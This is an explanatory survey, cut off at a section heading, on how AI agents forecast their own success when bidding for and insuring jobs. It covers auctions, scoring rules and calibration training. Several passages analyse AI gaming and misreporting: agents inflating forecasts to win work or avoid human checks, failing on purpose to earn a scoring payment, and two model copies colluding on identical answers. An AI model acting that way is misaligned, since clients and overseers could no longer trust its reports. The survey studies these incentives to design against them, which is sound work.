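Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each model's bid rather than letting the model choose it. They put the model's two forecasts into the break-even formula, with a $2 penalty for failure. Each model bid alone against a reserve price, the most the client would pay, drawn at random between $0 and $1. A bid below the reserve won the job, and the contract paid the reserve price on success rather than the bid. Under this rule, a bidder with an accurate estimate of its chances does best by bidding its true break-even price.

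The $2 penalty is large next to a fee that can't exceed $1, so small differences in confidence change bids a lot. Even if tokens were free, a model would need to forecast more than a two-thirds chance of success to bid below $1. Gemini's average forecast of 93% gives a bid of about 15 cents, which is below 85% of the possible reserves. GPT-5.2's average of 63% gives a bid of about $1.17, which is above all of them, so it could win only on tasks where its confidence was unusually high. If both had forecast their shared success rate of 80.6%, both would have bid around 50 cents and won about half the time. With a smaller penalty or higher fees, their win rates would have been much closer.

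Gemini had the highest profit partly because the contract paid the reserve price rather than its bid. On the jobs it won, Gemini bid about 15 cents, but the reserve averaged about 58, a little above its true break-even price. If it had been paid its own bid, it would have lost about 28 cents on each of those jobs. Its low bids won every job that paid more than break-even, along with many that paid less. The published profit of 30 cents per task also seems to leave out the $2 penalty on failed jobs. Charging that penalty at Gemini's actual failure rate reduces the profit to roughly 5 cents per task, about half of what it would have earned by quoting an 80.6% chance of success every time.

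No model came close to the profit of a bidder that knew in advance which tasks it would solve and declined the others. GPT-5.2 earned 0.6 cents per task, while it would have earned 38.5 cents with that knowledge. It would have earned about 10 cents by quoting its average success rate on every task. To earn the remaining 28 cents or so, it would have had to distinguish the tasks it would solve from those it would fail.

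### Showing models their own record

This split explains why models forecast slightly worse with Fradkin and Krishnan's card of past results than if they had simply copied the success rate from it. The card also gave each model its usual error in forecasting tokens and, where enough data existed, its record on the same software project. With the card, the average forecast of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, and the Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169. Copying the success rate would have scored 0.166.

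Average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents, although some wins moved from Gemini to the OpenAI models. In their blog post, Krishnan and Fradkin explain that the card improved the models' average forecasts but gave too little information about each task. In the nine-contract experiment, being more selective was enough to raise profits, but the model couldn't do half of those contracts. Here each model could do about four in five tasks, so turning down more work without knowing which tasks to avoid would mostly mean losing good jobs.

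Fradkin and Krishnan also built a small market in which the six models bid against one another for 50 of the tasks. Each stated a price and a chance of success, p, and the job went to the bidder with the highest score:

score = p × (value of the task − price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost.

The penalty increased with the stated p to discourage overconfidence. But the score multiplies the penalty by the bidder's stated chance of failure, 1 − p. Because the penalty was proportional to 0.5 + p, this product shrinks as p rises above 25%. An inflated forecast therefore still improves a bidder's score, and the bidder incurs the heavier penalty only if it wins and then fails.

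The market solved 29 of the 50 tasks, against 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone under the same conditions. In a repeat run it solved only 23, a drop that Fradkin and Krishnan attribute mainly to Gemini's aggressive bids crowding out better workers. A single model that assigned the jobs without any bidding solved 27, and a market whose bidders started from their past records solved 28. Since the same market scored 29 and then 23, none of these differences is reliable. The working environment had a larger effect, as GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 tasks when it had a command line and could see test results.

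### Correcting the bids first

A client can also correct the forecasts after the models make them. This can change which agent wins a job, though it doesn't change how one agent's jobs rank against each other. Suppose one agent forecasts a 95% chance of success but has succeeded 60% of the time when it gave that forecast, while another forecasts 75% and has succeeded 80% of the time. The job should go to the second agent.

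Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) built an auction around this idea in *Agora*. A planning model first splits each question into steps, unless the test supplies it already divided. Two candidate models state their confidence in each step, and a statistical correction adjusts these numbers before the auction picks a winner. They trained the correction on public tests with known answers, grouping similar tasks and relating stated confidence to success within each group. For Grok 4.1, the correction cut calibration error from 0.222 to 0.023.

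| Test | Single-model baseline | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

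On four of the five tests, an auction based on raw confidence did worse than using one model for everything. Correcting the confidence improved the result on all five. The AIME gain is only one extra answer out of 30. The MMLU-Pro figure is also inflated, because the system was learning from the true answers as it went. Without them it scored 70.7%, barely above the 70.0% that the strong model reached with planning and no auction.

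The gain on SPIQA was large because the models had different strengths. Grok found the right material 85% of the time and Qwen 67%, but Qwen more often gave excellent answers. The corrected auction sent 81% of the searches to Grok and many of the harder reasoning steps to Qwen. MarketBench's six models had nearly equal success rates on one kind of work, so reassigning jobs based on better average forecasts could gain little.

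Even when correction works, asking agents for estimates may add little to a good record of their past results. In another test, on questions that require combining several facts, Zhou and colleagues compared their auction with a simple lookup that chose a model for each question based on past results on similar questions. The auction scored 54.3 and the lookup 54.1. *Agora* also provides little evidence about agents with something to gain, since its models received no payment for winning.

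On SciCode, the gain over the single model was only 0.2 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because they trained the correction on competitive programming, not scientific code.

### What happens to the premium

The same overestimate distorts a premium far more than a bid. On the boat firm's job, it lowers the bid by a third and the premium by three quarters. A bid depends mainly on the chance of success, and the agent's 95% is fairly close to the true 80%, but a premium depends on the chance of failure, and the agent's 5% is only a quarter of the true 20%. If one failure in forty destroys the firm's data, an underwriter that accepts the agent's estimate puts the risk of a covered loss at 0.125% instead of 0.5%. It then charges $7.50, including its 20% loading, for a policy that costs it an average of $25 in claims.

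The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, reserves insurance for jobs where the client has more than the fee at stake. For a slide deck or a report, the standard relies on escrow alone, so nobody has to estimate a probability. Escrow isn't enough when the agent must handle the client's money before anyone can check the result, because a refund of the fee would hardly help if the agent lost that money. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses it on an unauthorized bet.

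For these jobs, the standard adds underwriting and collateral to the escrow. In one worked example, an agent charges a $2 fee to exchange $10, the premium is 20 cents, and the collateral is $1. If the client declines the premium or the operator refuses to post collateral, a human must explicitly accept the full risk for the job to continue.

The line between the two kinds of job is not always clear. Hua and colleagues treat tax filing as a job with only the fee at stake, but they warn that a wrong filing can lead to penalties and audits, which refunding the fee would not cover. The boat firm's migration involves no transfer of money, but the firm exposes its data before it can check the work, so it needs the second kind of protection.

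### A simulated underwriter

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs to see what happens when an underwriter misjudges risk. The sums at stake average about $112, with a few much larger, and the average chance of failure is 15%. The underwriter sees each job's true risk p through two kinds of error, missing some real dangers and raising some false alarms:

estimated risk = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false alarm rate.

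The collateral rises with the estimated risk along an S-shaped curve, from almost nothing to the full sum. The premium is the estimated risk times the amount the collateral doesn't cover, plus any loading. Clients judge the risk from a noisy memory of 100 past jobs and buy cover if it looks worth the price. Operators agree to post very small collateral 90% of the time, but full collateral only 10% of the time. When an operator refuses, half the clients go ahead uninsured and the rest cancel.

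With perfect estimates and no loading, clients bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. Hua and colleagues conclude that a fair premium is too low to keep an underwriter solvent. By their formulas, though, fair premiums match expected claims, so a deficit of this size probably came from bad luck on a few large jobs. An underwriter still needs a margin to survive bad luck, and with a 10% loading the one in the study finished $3,419 ahead.

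Underestimates did far more damage. When the underwriter missed every danger and raised no false alarms, it estimated every risk at zero and charged nothing for cover. Clients took cover on 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483. At some setting with few false alarms and many misses, clients' losses fell by as much as 91%, the best result in the simulation. But the simulated underwriter keeps paying claims after its money runs out. A real one would stop, and clients who had relied on the cheap cover would bear the later losses themselves. A growing number of customers is therefore not evidence that an underwriter has priced risk correctly.

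The boat firm's underwriter accepts a 5% estimate of the chance of failure when the true chance is 20%, so it behaves like a simulated underwriter that misses three quarters of the risk.

Overestimates kept the underwriter solvent by driving business away. When false alarms were common, clients' losses fell by about 53%, probably because much of the work was cancelled. Under the simulation's rules, of every 100 jobs for which the underwriter demands full collateral, about 10 go ahead with cover, 45 go ahead without it and 45 never happen. Most of the saving would then come from cancelled jobs, many of which would have gone well. The reported 40% to 42% drop in failures fits this explanation.

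The simulation applies the same error rates to every operator. But an underwriter that relied on agents' own forecasts would make its largest errors on the most overconfident agents and sell them the cheapest cover. The boat firm would pay $7.50 to insure work by an agent that states a 95% chance of success and $30 for an equally risky agent that states 80%. The first agent would also win the job because its bid is lower.

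## How can a scoring rule make honesty pay?

A client can pay for a forecast separately from the job. The agent states its chance of success before the job, and afterwards the operator receives a small payment that depends on both the stated chance and the result. Statisticians call the formula for this payment a scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no report earns more than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report earns less.

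The theory treats the agent and its operator as a single forecaster that has a belief and wants money. A proper scoring rule therefore removes a reason to misreport, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief.

### The Brier score as a payment

The Brier score becomes a payment if the client subtracts it from a dollar. When the agent reports r, the operator receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars on success and 1 − r² dollars on failure. If the agent believes the chance of success is p, it expects an average of

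p × (1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Multiplying out the brackets gives the right-hand side. The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r equals p and lowers the payment otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

Suppose the agent believes it has a 70% chance of success. Reporting 70% earns it 91 cents if it succeeds and 51 cents if it fails, an average of 79 cents. Reporting 90% earns it 99 cents or 19 cents, an average of 75 cents. Exaggerating therefore costs the agent $0.04 on average, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between its report and its belief.

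The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. Brier's original version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of the modern 0 to 1. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart did best by stating 30% every time, which scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale, the same as Flat. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on Brier's scale. Brier wrote that a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he stated only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

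Other rules look just as fair but reward exaggeration. The linear score pays the agent a dollar times the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a report of 70% earns 70 cents on success and 30 cents on failure. An agent that believes it has a 70% chance of success then expects 58 cents from reporting 70%, 66 cents from reporting 90% and 70 cents from reporting 100%. Even an agent that believes its chance is 51% would do best by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn against the linear score for this reason in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, though they grant that it has intuitive appeal.

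### The logarithmic score and confident errors

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which pays ln r on success and ln(1 − r) on failure. Both are negative, so the client would normally add a fixed sum. The average payment, p × ln r + (1 − p) × ln(1 − r), has slope p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it. The average payment is therefore highest when the agent honestly reports r = p. An agent that believes its chance of success is 70% expects −0.61 if it reports 70% and −0.76 if it reports 90%.

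The two rules differ most when an agent is very confident and wrong.

| Stated chance of success on a job that fails | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | unlimited |

An agent that already states a 99% chance of success risks almost nothing more under the Brier score by stating 99.9%, but under the logarithmic score, each tenfold cut in the stated chance of failure adds 2.3 to the penalty when a job fails. An agent that always stated 99% but succeeded on only 22% of jobs, roughly as Gemini 3 Pro did on SWE-bench Pro, would lose an average of 0.76 per job under Brier and 3.59 under the logarithmic score. If it stated 99.9% instead, those losses would rise to 0.78 and 5.39. The logarithmic score therefore deters false certainty better, but its penalty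 has no upper limit.

### A menu of bets

Both rules belong to a large family, and one construction produces all of it. Draw any convex curve G, meaning one that bends upward, above the probabilities from 0 to 1. A report of r selects the straight line that touches the curve at r, its tangent there. The height of that line at the right-hand edge, where p = 1, is the payment on success, and its height at the left-hand edge is the payment on failure:

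payment on success = G(r) + (1 − r) × G′(r)

payment on failure = G(r) − r × G′(r),

where G′ is the slope of the curve. The height of the line above any p in between is the average payment to an agent that believes p. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so no line is higher above p than the one that touches the curve there, and the honest report is the best choice. If the curve has no straight stretches, it is the only best choice.

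Conversely, every proper rule comes from some convex curve. Each report selects one straight line, and an honest report always selects the line that is highest at the agent's belief. An honest agent's expected payment therefore follows the upper edge of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. For the Brier payment, the curve is 1 − p + p². A report of 70% selects the line that rises from 51 cents to 91 cents, and a report of 90% selects a steeper one, from 19 cents to 99 cents.

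The computer scientist John McCarthy published this result for a finite number of outcomes in 1956. In a letter, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the paper had contained an error affecting the case of two possible outcomes, which is the case that applies to a job that either succeeds or fails. Savage developed the theory in 1971 as a foundation for subjective probability. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) extended McCarthy's result using convex analysis in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the complete characterization to Gneiting and Raftery's work, published as a journal article in 2007.

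Each line is a bet, so a scoring rule is a menu of bets. Reporting 70% under the Brier payment means taking 51 cents for certain and another 40 cents if the job succeeds. Moving up to 90% gives up 32 cents on failure to gain 8 cents on success, which raises the expected payment only if the chance of success is above 80%. Each small increase in the report is a further bet at slightly worse odds, so the agent should stop when the odds match its belief. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, point out that the forecaster only has to choose from the menu, without thinking in probabilities, and the client can infer a probability from its choice.

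The more sharply the curve bends at a step, the more money is staked on that step. Gneiting and Raftery show that the Brier score stakes the same amount on every step, while the logarithmic score stakes an amount proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)) on the step at probability q, which is about 25 times as much at 1% as at 50%. A client that will use the forecast to decide whether to hire a human instead could concentrate the stakes around the probability at which its decision changes.

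A scoring rule can also penalize overstating the chance of success more than understating it by the same amount. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies scoring rules as rewards for training language models, including one that pays r on success and r + ln(1 − r) on failure. Under this rule, an agent that believes its chance of success is 80% would lose an average of 3.9 cents by reporting 90% but only 1.9 cents by reporting 70%. Under Brier it would lose 1 cent either way. An underwriter might prefer the asymmetric rule, since underestimating risk does it more harm than overestimating it.

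### What the proof takes for granted

Everyone has to observe the outcome and agree on it. A proper rule rewards the agent for honestly reporting the probability of whatever triggers the payment, which may not be what the client cares about. If automatic tests decide whether the boat firm's migration succeeded, the honest report is the chance that it passes those tests. If records turn out to be missing a month later, the agent was paid for predicting the test result rather than whether the records were intact.

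The agent must also be unable to change the outcome. Under the Brier payment, an agent that honestly reports its probability p earns an average of 1 − p(1 − p) dollars, which rises to a full dollar when the job is certain to fail. An agent that can fail on purpose can therefore earn the full dollar by predicting failure and then causing it. Tan and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for calibration can similarly gain by deliberately answering wrongly.

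A scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if nothing else the agent values depends on its report. If a high forecast also wins the job or avoids a human check, the agent will inflate its forecast to get that benefit. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a small incentive of this kind means the rule is no longer strictly proper.

The client can add a fixed sum or a bonus for success without weakening the incentive to be honest, because neither depends on the forecast. Meteorologists often measure skill as the percentage improvement over a reference forecast, but Gneiting and Raftery note that paying for this improvement generally makes a proper rule improper. For the Brier score, the gain from misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows.

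### Forecasters who dislike risk

The proof also assumes a risk-neutral forecaster, one that values a gamble at its average payment. A risk-averse forecaster accepts a lower average payment if the payment varies less. Under the Brier payment, a report of 50% earns 75 cents whatever happens, so a risk-averse forecaster shifts its report toward 50%. Chambers and colleagues show that, in general, more risk-averse forecasters move toward whichever report pays the same in every outcome.

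Risk aversion can distort reports substantially. Take an operator whose entire wealth depends on one forecast and who values a payment by its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much to it. If its agent believes the chance of success is 70%, the operator does best by reporting about 65%. At a belief of 95%, it does best by reporting about 90%. It would report a failure risk of 1 in 1,000 as about 8 in 1,000, which would make a premium about eight times too high. For a large company that earns a few cents per forecast, risk aversion would make almost no difference.

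Risk aversion may still matter when the agent makes the choice, because the models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment behaved as if they were risk averse even when the stakes were single dollars.

One way to keep risk aversion from distorting an agent's report is to offer a fixed prize and let the score set the agent's chance of winning it. An agent that reports a 70% chance of success gets a 91% chance of the prize if the job succeeds and a 51% chance if it fails. Because the only two results are winning and not winning, even a very cautious agent wants the highest overall chance of winning. If it believes the job has a 70% chance of success, it has a 79% chance of winning if it reports 70% and a 75% chance if it reports 90%, so it has the same reason to report honestly as a risk-neutral agent.

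Chambers and colleagues credit the lottery idea to Savage, but note that in experiments with people, lotteries have sometimes worked worse than ordinary scoring rules. They also show that for two standard types of risk preference, a client that knows how risk averse the forecaster is can infer the forecaster's belief from the report. For the square-root operator, the client would infer a belief of 70% from a report of 65%.

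### Rare disasters

Suppose a more careful agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the boat firm's data but reports the risk as zero. Under the Brier payment, the false report costs its operator an average of 0.0001², or $0.00000001, which is less than the price of a single token. But if the loss would be $5,000, the same report lowers the premium from a fair 50 cents to zero.

Multiplying every payment by the same number keeps a rule proper and makes misreporting more expensive. But the client would have to multiply the Brier payment by a million for the false zero to cost even one cent on average, and up to $1 million would then depend on the forecast.

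The logarithmic score needs far less scaling than the Brier score because, as the forecasting textbook chapter *Scoring Rules* notes, it is more sensitive at small probabilities. A report of zero would risk an unlimited penalty, so a dishonest agent would pick a slightly higher number, such as one in a million. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000 and scores are paid in dollars, that report costs the agent an average of 0.036 cents, about 37,000 times as much as under the Brier score. Multiplying the payments by 277 raises the average cost to 10 cents.

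Limited liability can remove the incentive to report honestly. With payments multiplied by 277, an operator whose agent honestly reported a risk of 1 in 10,000 owes about $2,550 after a disaster, and one whose agent falsely reported one in a million owes about $3,830. If the operator has only $1,000, it loses $1,000 either way. When the job goes well, the honest report costs 2.8 cents and the false one almost nothing. Any report below about 2.7% leads to the same $1,000 loss after a disaster, so the operator does best by reporting the lowest possible number, whether the true risk is 1 in 50 or 1 in 10,000.

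Every other proper rule has the same limit. If the operator can lose at most $1,000 and the client pays no bonus after a disaster, a false report can cost the operator at most $1,000 extra when the disaster comes. At odds of 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is at most 10 cents, which is less than a 50-cent saving on the premium. The same is true at any probability, because the saving and the maximum expected penalty are both proportional to it. An operator that would keep the whole saving therefore has to put at least as much at risk as the disaster would cost. A large bonus for having predicted the disaster would remove this requirement, but it would also reward the operator for causing one.

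### Paying the agent to look

An agent may have to spend money to make a useful forecast. Suppose it succeeds on 80% of migrations and can spend 10 cents in tokens to inspect the database before forecasting. The inspection raises its estimate to 95% three times in four and lowers it to 35% otherwise. Under the Brier payment, the agent expects 84 cents if it reports 80% without inspecting, and 90.75 cents before token costs if it inspects first. The extra 6.75 cents doesn't cover the tokens, so the agent skips the inspection and honestly reports 80% on every job, like Flat.

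To make the inspection worthwhile, the client has to multiply the payments by at least 1.48. If it then charges a fixed $1.24 per forecast, an agent that skips the inspection earns nothing on average, and one that inspects earns just enough to cover the 10-cent cost. But an operator whose agent inspects, reports 95% and then fails would owe $1.10, more than ten times the cost of the inspection.

A different rule can give the agent a stronger incentive to inspect the job for the same stake. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper rule that most rewards becoming informed when payments must stay between fixed limits. For a single forecast, the best curve is a V with its point at the agent's belief before it inspects the job. In the migration example, the agent would choose between two bets, one paying 25 cents if the job succeeds and the other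 paying $1 if it fails. At an 80% chance of success, each bet is worth 20 cents on average, so an agent that hasn't inspected the job gains nothing by choosing one over the other. Inspecting raises the average payment by 14 cents, twice as much as under Brier with the same $1 limit. But the client learns only whether the agent puts the chance of success above or below 80%. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule gets the agent to report its exact estimate again and barely weakens the incentive to inspect.

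Under a logarithmic score, the multiplier is in effect a fixed price the client pays per unit of information, as the post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* explains. The expected gain from an inspection equals the multiplier times the information gained, measured as the fall in the forecast's uncertainty. For the migration, the price would have to be about 53 cents per unit to cover the 10 cents.

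In 1956, McCarthy considered the same problem of how to pay a weatherman who can run costly experiments. McCarthy proposed selling the weatherman the business that depends on the weather, combined with a fair side bet at the odds that held before any experiment. An owner runs exactly the experiments that are worth their cost. Likewise, an operator that took on all the boat firm's gains and losses from the migration would inspect as much as the firm would want. But McCarthy acknowledges in the letter that this fails if the contractor can't afford to buy the business.

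Payments have to grow further when nobody can observe the outcome. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) models agents that can either do the work, at a cost c, or skip it and guess at random. Honest work must earn at least c on average, lying after doing the work must earn no more than c, and guessing must earn no more than zero.

In one example, two agents label pictures as cats or tigers, which are equally common. Looking at a picture costs 0.1, say 10 cents, and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The client never learns the truth, so it pays each agent when the two agree and charges each when they disagree. Two agents that look agree 82% of the time, while an agent that guesses agrees with the other half the time. If the payment and the charge are both x, looking earns 0.82x − 0.18x = 0.64x on average, and guessing earns zero. To cover the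 10 cents, x must be at least about 15.6 cents.

If both agents have accuracy a, the same calculation gives x = c/(2a − 1)². The required payment is proportional to the cost of looking and rises steeply as accuracy falls toward 50%. At 60% accuracy, x is $2.50. If the client could check the true answer, it would need to pay only c/(2a − 1), or 50 cents. Agents' forecasts of their own success on hard repairs are often little better than chance, so paying for them based on agreement between agents could be very expensive.

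The client also has to know how accurate the agents are. If it sets x at 15.6 cents and the agents are only 80% accurate, looking earns them 5.6 cents, less than the 10 cents it costs. Setting x at $1 makes looking worthwhile at any accuracy above about 66%, but pays 90%-accurate agents 64 cents on average for 10 cents of work. Han and colleagues therefore begin with a trial period in which the client checks the agents' answers against the true ones and pays generously for correct answers. The client uses the results to estimate how often the agents agree, then switches to payments based on agreement and lowers them as its estimates improve.

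Their guarantee applies only when an agent's partner is already working honestly. If two copies of the same model ignore the picture and both answer "cat", they will agree every time and collect the full payment.

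## Can training produce honest estimates that hold on unfamiliar tasks?

An operator can pass a scoring rule's incentive on to its agent by using the rule as the reward in training. The trained model then quotes the kind of number that scored well on its training tasks, even when nobody will score the new quote. A client therefore needs to know how well this behavior carries over to other work.

### From scoring rule to training reward

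Developers commonly teach models to reason with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and a training program adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model gets no extra penalty for being certain when it is wrong.

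Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score to this reward and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reads a question, reasons in writing, answers, discusses how sure it is, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and computes

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 30%, they earn 0.51 and −0.09. The model attempts each question several times, and the training program reinforces the attempts that earned more than the average for that question.

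If an answer has probability p of being right, reporting p gives an average reward of p², and reporting anything else gives less. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This removes the incentive to fail on purpose that exists when the Brier score is the only reward.

### What the model learns

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They deleted some of the necessary paragraphs so that low confidence was sometimes justified. They tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

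| Training | Familiar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model judging the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was less than half that of ordinary training, but still seven times as large as on familiar ones. That error amounts to a typical gap of 21 points, which is larger than the 20% chance of failure on the boat firm's job. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics instead, RLCR's calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects.

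The model's ability to rank its answers carried over much better, with an AUROC of 0.69 on familiar questions and 0.68 on unfamiliar ones. Much of what RLCR taught the model was its success rate on the familiar questions. Its Brier score there was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a forecaster like Flat that always stated the 62.1% success rate. A success rate learned on one kind of question is of little use on another, but signs that an answer is unreliable may still apply. The ranking carried over less well when the model was trained on mathematics, with AUROC falling from 0.67 on familiar questions to 0.60 on unfamiliar ones.

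A model can give a poor estimate because it lacks information about its errors or because it reports that information poorly. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50, but the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72. The model therefore had usable information about its errors that its stated confidence left out, although training did not reward the omission. RLCR seems to have improved the reporting at least as much as the underlying knowledge.

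Prompting alone reduced calibration error far less than RLCR training did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis.

### Other training methods

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score more directly. Just before a model writes a confidence such as "80", it assigns a probability to every number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner computes the Brier penalty for each number, averages the penalties weighted by the model's probabilities, and adjusts the model to reduce that average.

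Li and colleagues trained three small models on questions like those used for RLCR. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on familiar questions, and from an average of 0.23 to 0.13 on four unfamiliar sets. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.42 on familiar questions and from an average of 0.31 to 0.25 on the unfamiliar sets. Qwen2.5-7B's error on school mathematics stayed at 0.13.

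The scoring rule used in training affects whether a model's remaining errors tend toward overconfidence or underconfidence. In July 2026, Tan and colleagues trained three small models with rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. The models mostly erred in the direction their reward penalized less, and a reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence.

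Training with the rule that penalizes overconfidence most came with a large loss of ability on one set of difficult mathematics problems. A Qwen model trained with this rule solved 33% of the easiest group of problems in that set, while the same model rewarded only for correctness solved 53%. On the other three question sets, the two versions' accuracy differed by no more than 3 points.

These methods mostly have the model state its confidence after it has reasoned to an answer, but an agent has to quote a price before it starts work. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after. Models trained this way on mathematics gave more reliable probabilities on unfamiliar science and trivia questions than the alternatives tested, but noticeable errors remained.

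### Training an agent to forecast the whole job

A job can take an agent dozens of actions, and its price depends on how the whole job ends. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state, with every action, their chance of completing the task. Once an attempt ends, a Brier reward compares the confidence at each step with the final outcome. High confidence at a correct early step therefore lowers the reward if the attempt later fails.

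The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three text-based simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Hathidara trained the model on recordings of past attempts, then measured how well its stated confidence separated steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones.

| Simulation | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC using only step number and text length |
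|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The last column shows why such scores need caution. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a formula that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's text can predict failure well. It beat the trained agent in two of the three simulations. After Hathidara statistically controlled for both measures, the trained agent still scored 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained one was close to chance. Training therefore added information beyond these two measures, though the WebShop result rests on only about 20 successful steps.

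Hathidara also compared six rewards for confidence on WebShop, including one that is not a proper scoring rule, and all six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88. But training with an improper rule could give a high AUROC and still produce the wrong probabilities.

In the next experiment, the agent learned from its own live attempts at ALFWorld chores. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different rewards and tested them on 128 chores they had not been trained on.

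| Measure | Untrained | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.9–20.3% |
| Average stated confidence | 47.5% | 8.2–16.3% |
| ECE | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| AUROC, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Success rate for the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56–66% |
| Success rate when attempting only the more promising half of tasks | 36.2% | 34.9–36.2% |

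The large fall in calibration error is less impressive than it looks, because the agent mostly learned to state low numbers. Failed attempts last longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent's Brier scores, from 0.044 to 0.054, were about what Flat would get by always stating the success rate, though the trained versions did slightly better than Flat in the first three steps.

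The agent's estimate at the first step is the closest the experiment comes to a quote, since the agent has read the task and chosen an action but seen no result. The untrained agent's estimates were barely better than chance at this point, and training raised their AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.70. But choosing the more promising half of the tasks worked no better after training. The untrained agent could already rank tasks well once it had seen the results of its first actions, so training mainly let it do so earlier. Training did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell which of several attempts at the same chore would succeed.

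There is little evidence beyond these chores. For a larger, 14-billion-parameter model, the improvement was small enough that it could be chance. On live WebShop tasks, the agents succeeded less than 2% of the time, which was too rare to test their forecasts. In TextWorld, training raised the success rate from 14.6% to 26.2%, and the agent got better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps. Hathidara could not determine whether the confidence reward caused this second improvement or the agent had become more consistent at stating a confidence in the required format.

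Hathidara describes the TextWorld experiment as transfer to a second environment, but the agent was trained again there. The experiment is therefore evidence about the training method. It doesn't test whether the estimates of an agent trained on chores will hold when a client hires it to play adventure games or migrate a database.

### A correction depends on the mix of jobs

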